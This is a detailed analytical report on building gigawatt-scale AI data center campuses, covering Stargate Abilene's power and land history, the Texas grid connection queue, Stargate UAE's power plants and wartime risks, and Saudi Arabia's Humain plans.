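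The results since then are mixed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates land clearing in Abilene to the end of May 2024 and the first working building to September 2025, 16 months later. The last two of the eight buildings probably opened around 1 November 2026, taking the campus past a gigawatt of facility power 29 months after clearing began. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an analysis by the energy research firm Cleanview, reports that Amazon started building its New Carlisle campus at about the same time as the Abilene developers and passed a gigawatt in March 2026. New Carlisle runs on grid power, so on-site generation isn't always the quickest route to a gigawatt.

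Construction speed also varies widely within the United States. According to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, xAI took six months to build about 200 MW of cooling capacity in Memphis, while a similar amount took 15 months in Abilene. xAI was faster partly because it converted existing buildings. Quartz (2026) reported a projection that the Memphis campus would reach a gigawatt in 12 months. The nine-month gap between Memphis and Abilene is nearly as large as the ten-month gap between the American and British averages in the Carnegie model.

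Reported build times also depend on when the count starts. Published times for Abilene's first phase include 12, 13, 15 and 16 months. Cleanview counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction in September 2024, while Epoch AI counts 16 months from land clearing. This four-month difference is twice the gap in build times between the United States and the UAE.

### Scaling from 100 MW to a gigawatt

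Developers open gigawatt campuses building by building, but multiplying by ten assumes the whole campus is either on time or late. Each Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power, about the size of the Carnegie data center, and can be late on its own. The developer, Crusoe, planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they opened in late May at the earliest. At the Carnegie rate for short delays, two months for two buildings costs about $240 million. A late substation that held up the whole campus would cost several times as much.

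The Carnegie team assumed that every data center would take one year to go from its first running chips to full capacity. Abilene took 13 months to go from 103 to 824 MW, so the assumption can work for much larger sites, but one year is too short for others. The Stargate campus in Shackelford County was about to start operating in September 2026, and Epoch AI expects its tenth building to open in November 2028. A 720 MW project in Northumberland, England, should open in 2030 but won't be complete until 2036. A campus that takes six years to fill is worth much less than ten of the modeled data centers.

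Larger sites may also take longer to get their first chips. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that construction typically takes one to two years for large data centers and one to three years for those above a gigawatt. The increase is modest because crews can work on several buildings at once. These estimates are based on sites that companies chose to build, mostly in the United States, so they are a poor guide to countries where large projects stall before construction.

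### Customers and available power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model assumes the same revenue in all ten countries. They also checked what Google and Amazon charged to rent an older generation of Nvidia chips in January 2026. Prices in most countries were within 10% of each other, but South Korea's were 23% higher. If 5% more revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, 10% more revenue would add 17%, nearly twice the spread in value across the top five countries. South Korea's higher prices would add almost 40%, far more than it loses to its long timeline. Those prices apply only to inference, and they may fall as Korea adds capacity. Even so, a country where customers will pay more could make up for a slow start.

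Differences in value between sites are also too small to explain the American lead over Europe in computing capacity. Finland ranks in the top five, yet has no gigawatt campus in operation. An 18-month delay reduces a site's value by less than 9%, so a data center in a slow country would still be well worth building. If power were available everywhere at the modeled speeds, companies short of computing capacity should be building in all ten countries.

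One explanation is that chips are scarce. A company that expects a fixed number of processors on a certain date will fill the first sites with power before sending any to slower ones. The second explanation is that many countries can't supply a gigawatt in one place at a reasonable price. The Carnegie model can't test the second explanation, because it values a single 100 MW data center and assumes that the power for it will eventually arrive.

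## How did Abilene, Texas, get its power and land?

The Stargate campus in Abilene opened quickly because work on its land and grid connection began before the AI project. Lancium, a Houston energy company, started preparing the site for bitcoin mining in 2021, well before AI companies were looking for a gigawatt of power at a single site. When the builder, Crusoe, started work in June 2024, the site already had a 200 MW substation and plans for a much larger one. A developer that applied for a similar connection in mid-2026 would have joined a queue of requests totaling more than five times the Texas grid's record demand.

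### A bitcoin site with room to grow

Taylor County and the City of Abilene approved Lancium's project in December 2021. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021) describes a campus of about 800 acres that would start at 200 MW and could grow to more than a gigawatt. It would house bitcoin mining and other electricity-intensive work. Michael McNamara, Lancium's chief executive, said the company chose Abilene partly for its nearby wind and solar power and room for growth.

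Lancium planned to run the campus as a Controllable Load Resource, a customer that can cut its demand to help balance the grid. EnergyTech's *Lancium breaks ground on company's Abilene Clean Campus* reports that McNamara promised at the groundbreaking to return power to the grid when it was needed most. Bitcoin miners can switch off at short notice and lose little compared with AI companies.

The early funding was modest. State of the Division (2021), a local blog, reported that Lancium had raised $150 million in November 2021, including $100 million from Hanwha Solutions, a South Korean energy company. By then Lancium had bought 2,350 acres in Texas. Hanwha therefore helped pay for the groundwork for the first Stargate site, although South Korea has no comparable campus.

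Published figures for the size of the Abilene site range from 800 to 1,400 acres, probably because Lancium kept adding land. CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas* reports that the site covered 1,100 acres when Crusoe arrived. It also reports that 200 MW was already available and that Lancium expected to have 1,000 MW energized by 2025.

Two substations connect the campus to the lines of the local utility, AEP Texas. Lancium built the first in 2022 and expanded it in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The second, rated at 1 GW, was still under construction in March 2025. Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in an industry directory, reports that the campus's 345-kilovolt substation was energized in March 2026, so Lancium missed its target for the larger connection despite starting early. Together the two substations can carry about 1.2 GW, almost exactly what the eight Stargate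 buildings would draw at full load.

### Who owns, builds and uses the campus

Lancium owns the land and the electrical equipment that serves the whole campus. Robb (2025) explains in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* that Lancium's role is limited to finding land and providing power. Crusoe, a former bitcoin miner, leases land from Lancium and builds the data centers. Oracle, the cloud company, owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

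The customer changed during construction. In 2024, Lancium and Crusoe announced a 200 MW data center as the first phase of a 1.2 GW development, which NBC DFW described as part of a wider move from bitcoin to AI. Oracle originally planned to lease the site and pass it on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. Data Center Dynamics reported that the contract was believed to have moved to Stargate after OpenAI announced that programme in January 2025. The land and grid connection did not depend on which company signed the lease.

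### From cleared land to 824 MW

The table gives the main steps. The power figures are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power in operation, and they agree with Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings.

| Date | Step | IT power running |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | City and county approve Lancium's campus | 0 |
| 2022 | Lancium builds the 200 MW substation | 0 |
| June 2024 | Crusoe starts construction | 0 |
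| January 2025 | Crusoe applies for an air permit for its gas plant | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 opens | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | Building 2 opens | 206 MW |
| January 2026 | Crusoe finishes the gas plant | 206 MW |
| March 2026 | The larger substation starts up | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 open | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | Oracle reports six buildings delivered | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 open (estimated) | 824 MW |

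Both phases ran late. Crusoe expected to energize the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and to complete the other six by mid-2026. The November date is the least certain in the table because Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, and Epoch AI assumed they would take as long to fit out as Building 3 had. In August the state also stopped approving the start-up of large data centers, but Abilene's larger substation was already running by then, so the campus may not have needed another approval.

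The on-site gas plant has a capacity of 360 MW. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that Crusoe cleared ground for it in December 2024, a month before applying for the permit, and finished it 13 months later. GE Vernova and Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, made the turbines. In his notes on the site, Glenn Lockwood describes the plant as backup power with no connection to the public grid.

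Cleanview thinks the turbines may have had a larger role at first, by letting training start before the full grid connection was ready. The dates suggest that any such role was limited, because the original substation was enough for the first two buildings, by Epoch AI's account, and the larger one started up two months before the third and fourth opened. The campus was using both gas and grid power in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). But Abilene is mainly a grid-powered site, since the substations could supply the whole finished campus and the gas plant only about 30% of it.

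### How large users connect to the Texas grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves most of the state. Before a customer that wants 75 MW or more, called a large load, can connect, engineers must study whether the lines can carry the extra demand. Until 2026 they studied one project at a time. That worked when there were few applicants, but each new project could change the study results for the ones behind it.

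Requested load then grew much faster than the grid. Requests totaled 38 GW in September 2022, when the record begins in LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a compilation of ERCOT's reports. The total rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Texas added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025. By June 2026 the queue had reached about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centers, according to ERCOT's *Assessing The Grid* (2026). The grid's record demand, set in August 2023, is 85.5 GW.

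Most of the projects in ERCOT's large-load queue will never be built. In March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9 GW of large loads to start up but had observed only 3.9 GW in operation. The queue also grew by 172 GW that month, mostly because ERCOT added 137 new submissions at once. Speculative requests still slow down serious ones, because engineers can't tell in advance which developers have customers and money.

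Senate Bill 6, which Texas enacted in June 2025, tries to separate serious requests for power from speculative ones. An applicant for 75 MW or more must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. The disclosure rule targets developers that apply in several places but intend to build in one. Data centers that connect after 2025 must also be able to cut their demand when ERCOT orders emergency blackouts, and ERCOT can tell some of them to switch to their backup generators before it orders blackouts.

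In June 2026 the state's utility regulator approved a procedure that replaces most of the one-by-one studies. Under the process ERCOT (2026) outlined that month, its engineers study all eligible projects as a group and publish a plan for the transmission lines the projects need. Each project then gets an allocation of megawatts, limited to what the grid can support at its location. To enter the first group, called Batch Zero, a project needs completed technical studies and a financial commitment, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. New technical rules also cover how data centers behave during brief drops in voltage, because the grid could become unstable if many of them disconnected at once.

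These conditions removed more than half of the queue but left far more than Texas can connect soon. As of late July, ERCOT (2026) counted about 205 GW as eligible for Batch Zero, 2.4 times the record demand. Another 315 projects had no qualifying study.

Batch Zero stopped almost as soon as it began. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center in the queue, as Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. According to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*, Abbott complained in his letter that some data centers had not answered a state survey of their water and power use, and he directed ERCOT to refuse connection to projects that broke the rules. In response, ERCOT (2026) paused the Batch Zero study and stopped approving the start-up of data centers of 75 MW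 or more. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that the first group would not move forward until mid-December, after a review of its effects on local communities.

Getting grid power for a new campus in Texas is therefore harder than Abilene's history suggests. Lancium warned the regulator about this in 2024 or soon after, in slides that cite research from April 2024. It described the transmission system as "Sold Out" and reported that new requests were outpacing approvals by over 1,300%. Lancium stood to benefit from faster approvals, but the later queue figures support its warning.

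### The tax abatement and what Abilene expected

The city and county approved tax abatements for Lancium in December 2021, and the city annexed the land. Urban Renewal Atlas' *Taylor County* puts the abatement at 85%, which would leave $150 million of every $1 billion of covered property taxable. The 85% figure is uncertain because the development corporation's announcements don't include a rate.

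In return, Lancium and its customers planned to invest $2.4 billion in a bitcoin site over 20 years and create 57 full-time jobs. The development corporation projected that the site would have a total economic impact of $993.4 million over the same period, or about $50 million a year. When officials approved the eight-building expansion in March 2025, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) spoke of hundreds of well-paid technology jobs, and Taylor County's top elected official, Phil Crowley, expected new tax revenue for emergency services and county programs.

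Epoch AI estimates that the finished campus cost $31.2 billion, about 13 times the investment planned in 2021, though much of that is for chips. The local governments had agreed to incentives for a much smaller project and got a far larger tax base than they had planned. A town negotiating today knows what a gigawatt campus is worth and could reasonably ask for more.

### OpenAI leaves the expansion and Microsoft takes it

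OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW. Lancium bought more land in 2025, and clearing for two more buildings began that November. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists the first, Building 9, at an estimated $6.3 billion and about 738,000 square feet.

OpenAI then decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest in the site, and in March 2026 Crusoe announced that the two buildings would go to Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that they will open in September and November 2027 with 336 MW of IT power each, more than three times that of one of the original buildings. Clearing had already begun when OpenAI changed its plans, but the land and power were valuable enough on their own to attract another large customer quickly. A host country,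 by contrast, usually wants a famous AI company to commit before it prepares a site.

The power supply for this expansion is less clear. The two substations match the needs of the original eight buildings, which leaves little for another 900 MW. Crusoe has ordered 29 GE Vernova turbines totaling nearly 1 GW, and only five were part of the first gas plant. Crusoe hasn't said where the rest will go. Cleanview suggests that most or all could be for Abilene, and if so, they would most likely power the Microsoft buildings.

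### A campus without a grid connection

Vantage is developing the second Stargate site about 20 km away in Shackelford County. Unlike the original campus, it will run on its own gas-fired microgrid, a small network of generators that serves only the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 1,400 MW of IT power and a cost of $53 billion. Including cooling, the site would need about 2 GW, considerably more than the original campus.

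Vantage began clearing land for its campus in August 2025, when Texas already had far more requests for grid connections than it could meet. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the first building would start operating in August 2027, based on state filings plus six months for installing equipment. But by September 2026 the campus was about to open, almost a year earlier than estimated. If it opened that autumn, Vantage took about as long as Crusoe had taken for its first building in Abilene, even though Vantage had no substation ready when it started.

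With on-site gas, a developer can therefore power at least the first building without an early place in the queue. This requires turbines and a large supply of gas, which not every country has. Of the seven Stargate sites in the United States, at least three use on-site gas plants, two in Texas and one in New Mexico. The sites in Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio rely on the grid.

### What another country could copy

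Abilene was fast when measured from Crusoe's start, but much of the slow work was finished before an AI company needed the site. The first building took 45 months from Lancium's local approval in December 2021, longer than the 42 months for Germany, the slowest country in the Carnegie model. The comparison is rough because the Carnegie figure leaves out early site work and Lancium wasn't preparing for AI during most of its wait.

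Lancium's timing was largely luck. It chose Abilene for bitcoin and renewable energy, and the 2021 announcement doesn't mention artificial intelligence. Lancium was also early, since ERCOT's large-load queue was still only about a twelfth of its present size nine months after the local approval. Later applicants in Texas cannot repeat that, and neither can a country whose grid already has a long queue of data center requests, unless it is willing to reorder the queue.

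Lancium and Crusoe are nevertheless trying to repeat their method in Childress County, Texas, with a 1 GW grid-connected campus for an unnamed technology company. EnergyCapital reported that construction was due to start in the third quarter of the year, the same quarter in which the state paused its connection process. The site covers only 270 acres (about 1.1 square kilometers). Most countries can find that much land, but finding it next to a strong enough grid is hard.

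Some of Abilene's advantages come from being in Texas. A developer there can use gas power if the grid connection is late, and the local governments were able to annex the site and cut its taxes quickly. The nearby wind and solar farms that attracted Lancium are also hard to reproduce in a small, densely populated country. Neighboring sites share these advantages, which helps explain why OpenAI's programme put a second campus just over the county line.

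Other countries can most easily copy the order of the work. A government, utility or private developer can acquire land, reserve a grid connection and build a first substation before it has a customer, then add capacity as customers arrive. Lancium's $150 million funding round of 2021, which also covered other sites, was less than half of one percent of what the Abilene campus eventually cost. The later stages were much more expensive, and Lancium raised another $600 million in 2025 for the first 1.2 GW, by which time it had tenants. The main risk is reserving scarce grid capacity for a site that attracts no customers. Texas now has the opposite problem, with hundreds of developers trying to do what Lancium did and no quick way to tell which will build.

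## How is Abu Dhabi building its campus, and what did the Iran war change?

Abu Dhabi was planning power plants for AI at least five months before it announced a campus to use them. Lancium prepared the Abilene site in much the same order, but most of the companies involved in Abu Dhabi have links to the state. By December 2026 they had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW. The Iran war, which began in February 2026, seems to have done little to delay those buildings, but it has led officials to reconsider putting all 5 GW in one place.

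### The plan of May 2025

The American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The plan was for 5 GW of data center capacity on 10 square miles (26 square kilometers), with power from nuclear, solar and gas plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and run it with American partners. Only American hyperscalers and other approved cloud providers would be able to use the computing, and they could serve customers across the region with it. Nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE.

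The Abu Dhabi site has more land than a 5 GW campus needs. The original Abilene campus fits about 1.2 GW of facility power on roughly 4.5 square kilometers, and at that density 5 GW would need about 19 square kilometers.

The first phase is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 announced with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* treats the gigawatt as IT power, so the cluster would draw 1.2 to 1.4 GW with cooling. Epoch AI puts the cost at $37.9 billion, while a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), gives $30 billion.

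OpenAI is the only AI company publicly tied to this phase as a user. In October 2025, G42 was also in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and AMD, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Microsoft is an obvious candidate for later phases. It is G42's biggest customer, has invested $1.5 billion in the company and holds a seat on its board (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, 2025).

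### Who builds the campus and who supplies the power

Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary that runs 30 data centers in the UAE, is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42 and chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. According to Data Center Dynamics, Khazna took on two minority shareholders in April 2025, the Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor MGX and the American private equity firm Silver Lake.

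Three other companies handle the electricity:

- Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), the state utility, forecasts demand, plans new capacity, buys the power and decides which plants run.
- Abu Dhabi National Energy Company (TAQA) builds and owns power plants, and its transmission arm builds the lines.
- Masdar, in which TAQA has a 43% stake, develops renewable power.

This arrangement lets Abu Dhabi build a power plant without waiting for a data center customer to sign a contract. EWEC agreed in April 2025 to buy the output of a new gas plant at Al Dhafra for 24 years. TAQA then financed 85% of the plant's $980 million cost with debt from 14 lenders, including HSBC, Germany's KfW and two large Chinese banks, according to Rahman's *Taqa and Ewec complete $980 million Al Dhafra power plant deal*. Because EWEC is buying the power, the banks don't have to judge whether OpenAI will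 still want it in the 2040s. If the data centers open late, EWEC can sell the electricity to other customers.

Karen Young, an energy researcher at Columbia University, said in MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025) that other markets would struggle to replicate this combination of state-owned assets and purchase contracts. Chambers' legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) also links EWEC's central role to how quickly Abu Dhabi can order new capacity.

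The Al Dhafra gas plant isn't especially quick to build. It is due 25 months after EWEC signed the contract, while Crusoe built its 360 MW plant in Abilene in 13 months, though Al Dhafra will be nearly three times as large. Much of Al Dhafra's advantage comes from an early start. TAQA was already procuring the plant on a fast track in December 2024, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024).

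### The new power plants

Abu Dhabi is building two power projects with data centers in mind.

| Project | Size | Developer | Cost | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Dhafra gas plant | 1 GW from four turbines | TAQA | $980 million | May 2027 |
| Solar and battery project | 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries, to supply 1 GW around the clock | Masdar | about $6 billion | 2027 |

Some accounts add a third source, gas turbines on the campus itself, but these are probably the turbines that TAQA ordered for Al Dhafra. The claim comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. As Mordi reports on the website Aigazine, the firm described four 340 MW AE94.3 turbines from the Italian company Ansaldo Energia, installed on site. TAQA ordered four AE94.3A turbines from Ansaldo, according to Enerdata's *Ansaldo Energia will provide gas turbines for a 1 GW project*. The number, model and expected output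 all match. If they are the same turbines, including both would count about a gigawatt twice.

TAQA will sell the plant's electricity to EWEC, and TAQA's transmission arm will build the lines. Stargate UAE is therefore a grid-powered campus, like the original campus in Abilene and unlike the neighboring one in Shackelford County. Even if the plant stands next to the data centers, it isn't on-site generation in the usual sense, because it isn't on the customer's side of the meter.

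The grid connection may also help explain the plant's low price. Holbrook and colleagues estimated that on-site power for a gigawatt of computing would cost about $5 billion, five times as much as Al Dhafra. An isolated site needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance, while a campus on the grid can draw on other plants.

#### Why desert heat reduces the output

DirectIndustry's *Gas turbine AE94.3A* lists an output of 340 MW for each turbine running on its own, so four should produce 1,360 MW. SemiAnalysis expects them to produce only about 1 GW in the desert. Manufacturers rate gas turbines at an air temperature of 15°C, and output falls in hotter air.

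The first is that hot air is less dense. Air at 50°C is about 11% less dense than at 15°C. A turbine takes in a roughly constant volume of air each second, so on a hot day a smaller mass of air drives the blades.

The second reason is that hot air takes more work to compress. The turbine has to compress the air before burning fuel in it, and the compressor runs on power from the turbine's own blades. At 50°C, it needs about 12% more work for each kilogram of air. If the compressor normally takes half of the power from the blades, the other half, which drives the generator, shrinks by about 12%. A simplified estimate combines the two effects:

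0.89 × 0.88 × 1,360 MW ≈ 1,065 MW

The result is close to the plant's official capacity of 1 GW. TAQA appears to have sized the plant for the hottest days, so it should be able to produce more power in winter.

Al Dhafra is also an open-cycle plant, which releases its hot exhaust instead of using it to make steam for a second turbine. Open-cycle plants are simpler to build and quick to start, but they burn more fuel, which is easier to accept in a country with plenty of gas. DirectIndustry lists an efficiency of 40.3% for the turbine alone and about 60% with a steam turbine, so Al Dhafra will need roughly 50% more gas per unit of electricity than if it had one.

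#### Solar power at night

Supplying 1 GW around the clock takes 24 gigawatt-hours a day. To produce that, the solar panels would have to average about 19% of their peak output over 24 hours, or slightly more to cover battery losses. That is realistic for a desert site. Full batteries could deliver 1 GW for 19 hours, longer than any night in Abu Dhabi. Several dusty or cloudy days in a row would be harder to cover.

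An industry source told MEED in 2024 that TAQA's gas plant was designed as backup for Masdar's solar project. Cook (2025) notes in *Ansaldo Energia Supplies AE94.3A Turbines, Generators for Al Dhafra Plant* that the turbines suit that role because they can respond quickly when demand or solar output changes. MEES, an energy newsletter, also reports that the gas plant will support the solar project and that both are meant to supply data centers.

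The two projects therefore don't add up to 2 GW of reliable power. On a bad day for solar, the gas plant may have to supply most of the gigawatt that the panels and batteries were meant to provide. Stargate UAE will need more than a gigawatt once cooling is included, so it will still depend on the rest of the grid at times.

It will also depend on the existing grid at first. The two finished buildings will draw 240 to 280 MW with cooling, and neither new project is due before 2027.

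The gas plant, the solar project and new transmission lines are part of one investment programme worth 36 billion dirhams ($9.8 billion). About a quarter of the money is for the grid, according to Enerdata. TAQA and EWEC say in their statement on the gas plant, carried by Zawya, that the grid work will connect the new plants to new sources of demand. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, the whole programme costs about a quarter as much as the first gigawatt of the campus.

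Chinese companies have a large role in the solar project. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, but Masdar chose Jinko Solar and JA Solar for the panels, CATL for the batteries, and PowerChina as one of its two main contractors.

The full 5 GW campus would need far more power. It could use as much electricity as a quarter of current UAE demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). In April 2025, MEED listed gas plants of 2.5 GW and 3.3 GW among Abu Dhabi's upcoming projects, though they would also serve other customers. MEED also reported that procurement for the next phase of the Barakah nuclear plant could slip by a year or two, so new nuclear power is unlikely to arrive in time for the campus's early phases.

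### The first 200 MW

Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 9 June 2025. By October, Khazna had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and received its first mechanical systems, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Satellite images from November showed two partly built data centers and no clear sign of others.

Both buildings were finished by early December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that they were entering commissioning, the tests of power and cooling that come before normal operation. They will provide 200 MW once those tests are complete, but no evidence yet shows that customers are using any of this capacity.

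Khazna finished its first 200 MW about 18 months after clearing began. Crusoe was about as fast in Abilene, where it had 206 MW running after about 19 months, although Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said in 2025 that he didn't think such fast progress was possible anywhere else in the world.

Khazna was slower in Ajman, a smaller emirate to the north, where its 100 MW data center fell more than a year behind schedule, according to Epoch AI. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the data center was about to be delivered. The campus buildings were three to six months behind Ajman in November 2025 but reached completion at about the same time. Khazna evidently gave the campus priority, or had learned from the earlier project.

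The date for the full gigawatt is less certain. Al Naqbi said in October 2025 that Khazna was aiming to finish within three years, or by October 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, which assumes that construction of eight more buildings would begin over several months from about December 2025 and that each would take 18 months. But Telecompaper describes crews as only starting to mobilize for the next phase in December 2026. If all eight buildings started then and took 18 months each, they would be ready in June 2028. Staggering them, as Crusoe did in Abilene, would leave little time to spare before Khazna's October 2028 target.

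Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site is from November 2025, so its analysts may have missed an earlier start on some of these buildings. If they didn't, January 2028 now looks at least five months too early.

### What the war damaged and threatened

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon's status page still showed disruption to its cloud services in the region.

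Iran then threatened Stargate UAE directly. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. The location may have seemed secure in 2025, but Iran has targeted the base during the war.

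The war also raised costs for projects that Iran never hit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle construction materials, and that some developers changed their rules on working in person. Ordinary commercial policies often exclude damage from armed conflict, and the price of separate war insurance rose nineteen-fold by one estimate, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Insurers also reduced the amount of cover they would offer.

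The war doesn't seem to have delayed the first two buildings much. G42 had promised the first 200 MW in 2026 and completed construction in December, although commissioning may run into 2027. Khazna had ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times before the war, which probably protected the schedule. The eight remaining buildings will have that advantage only if the same orders covered them.

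### The short-war and long-war scenarios

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also ran their model of a 100 MW data center for two wartime scenarios, separate from their main ranking.

| Scenario | Delay | Increase in non-IT construction costs | War insurance per year | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | 1.7% lower |
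| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital cost | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries. The Carnegie team calls all these estimates highly uncertain because there is little good data on the war's effects.

The short war lowers the site's relative value by 5.2 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of that loss comes from the six-month delay, which lowers a site's value by about 3.5% at the American rate. In the long war, the loss is 11.3 points. Delay accounts for about half of it, and insurance and construction costs account for the rest. With an 18-month delay and no other costs, the UAE would rank fourth instead of sixth. Delay is therefore a less dominant factor for a country under attack than in the rest of the model.

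Insurance could cost much more than either scenario assumes. On a campus worth $37.9 billion, a 1% premium is $379 million a year. The quoted price of $5 million for $100 million of cover is 5%. If that price covered a full year and G42 could insure the whole campus at the same rate, it would pay about $1.9 billion a year, nearly three times the cost of a gigawatt of electricity at American prices. Owners may insure only part of a site, and crisis prices usually fall. But G42 may have to bear much of the risk itself, which is easier for a company close to the state than for an ordinary developer.

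The scenarios also assume that rental prices stay the same. But customers might demand a discount for putting their chips within range of Iranian missiles, or refuse to run their most important work there. By the model's ratio, a 5% discount would lower the site's value by about 8.5%, more than a one-year delay would.

The construction record so far fits the short-war scenario better, but it covers only one phase. The war may have larger effects on the 4.8 GW not yet built.

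### A plan to disperse and harden the rest

In September 2026, six anonymous sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer site.

The first phase would stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from attack from the air. For the rest of the project, officials were considering several kinds of protection:

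- drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment
- blast-resistant concrete
- additional backup power and cooling
- some underground buildings, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains

Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the mountain sites would probably be in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah, in the north and northeast.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned, but that the specifics were "subject to continuous review" against the security and resilience standards for critical infrastructure. G42 didn't deny the report, and its statement is consistent with a new layout. Reuters couldn't establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and schedules, so the dispersal is best treated as likely but undecided.

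Dispersing the campus would reduce computing performance only slightly, because distances within the UAE are short. In the earlier example, fiber links between ten sites add about 1% to construction costs. The main drawbacks would be in power and construction. Each site would need its own substation and lines, while the current programme was planned around a few large projects in one emirate. Sites in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah would also require Abu Dhabi's power companies to work across emirate borders.

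Burying the buildings would protect the chips, but the cooling equipment, gas turbines, solar panels and most power lines would have to stay in the open. An attacker could shut down the data center by hitting any of these, although replacing a transformer or a row of chillers costs far less than replacing the chips. Several smaller sites would limit the loss from a single strike, which may be a better reason to disperse than any extra protection from concrete.

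Other Emirati projects are already spread out. Khazna has a site in Ajman, and Centix Global AI plans a 200 MW campus in Al Ain, about 130 km east of the city of Abu Dhabi. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reports that Centix has signed a framework agreement, an early step well before construction.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

The other large Gulf plan belongs to Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia launched in May 2025. According to Patel and colleagues, Humain planned to install up to 500 MW of AMD-based systems, for about $10 billion, and another 500 MW of Nvidia-based systems. Together they would total a gigawatt over five years, the same as Stargate UAE, but the plan didn't put it all on one campus.

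Humain's first order was much smaller, at 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If they used as much power per chip as the first cluster at Colossus 2, they would need about 40 MW, or 4% of the five-year target. Humain also agreed with Amazon Web Services on a $5 billion "AI Zone", and Oracle committed $14 billion to Saudi Arabia over ten years. These sums are evidence of interest, but not of how many megawatts the companies will build or when.

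Patel and colleagues judged that Saudi capacity was growing fast but was more scattered than the UAE's, that American hyperscalers were already dominant there, and that local companies were less mature than G42. Epoch AI's count supports caution about how much has been built since, because any Saudi site in its database in late November 2026 must have been smaller than the 473 MW campus in Malaysia.

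### Is the Gulf a cluster yet?

Judged by what is operating, the Gulf is not a cluster of gigawatt-scale AI campuses. The UAE has 200 MW in commissioning near Al Dhafra and 100 MW about to be delivered in Ajman. Together they are smaller than the Malaysian site and less than a quarter the size of Colossus 2. Saudi Arabia has a gigawatt target but no known campus near that size. In Qatar, the developer Syntys broke ground on a 20 MW facility in November 2026.

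The case for calling the Gulf a cluster depends on Stargate UAE, which has land, a builder, a major customer and new power plants under construction. Few projects outside the United States have all four. In May 2025, nine months before the war, SemiAnalysis forecast more than 6 GW of data center capacity in the Middle East by 2030. Reaching that would take several phases the size of Stargate UAE.

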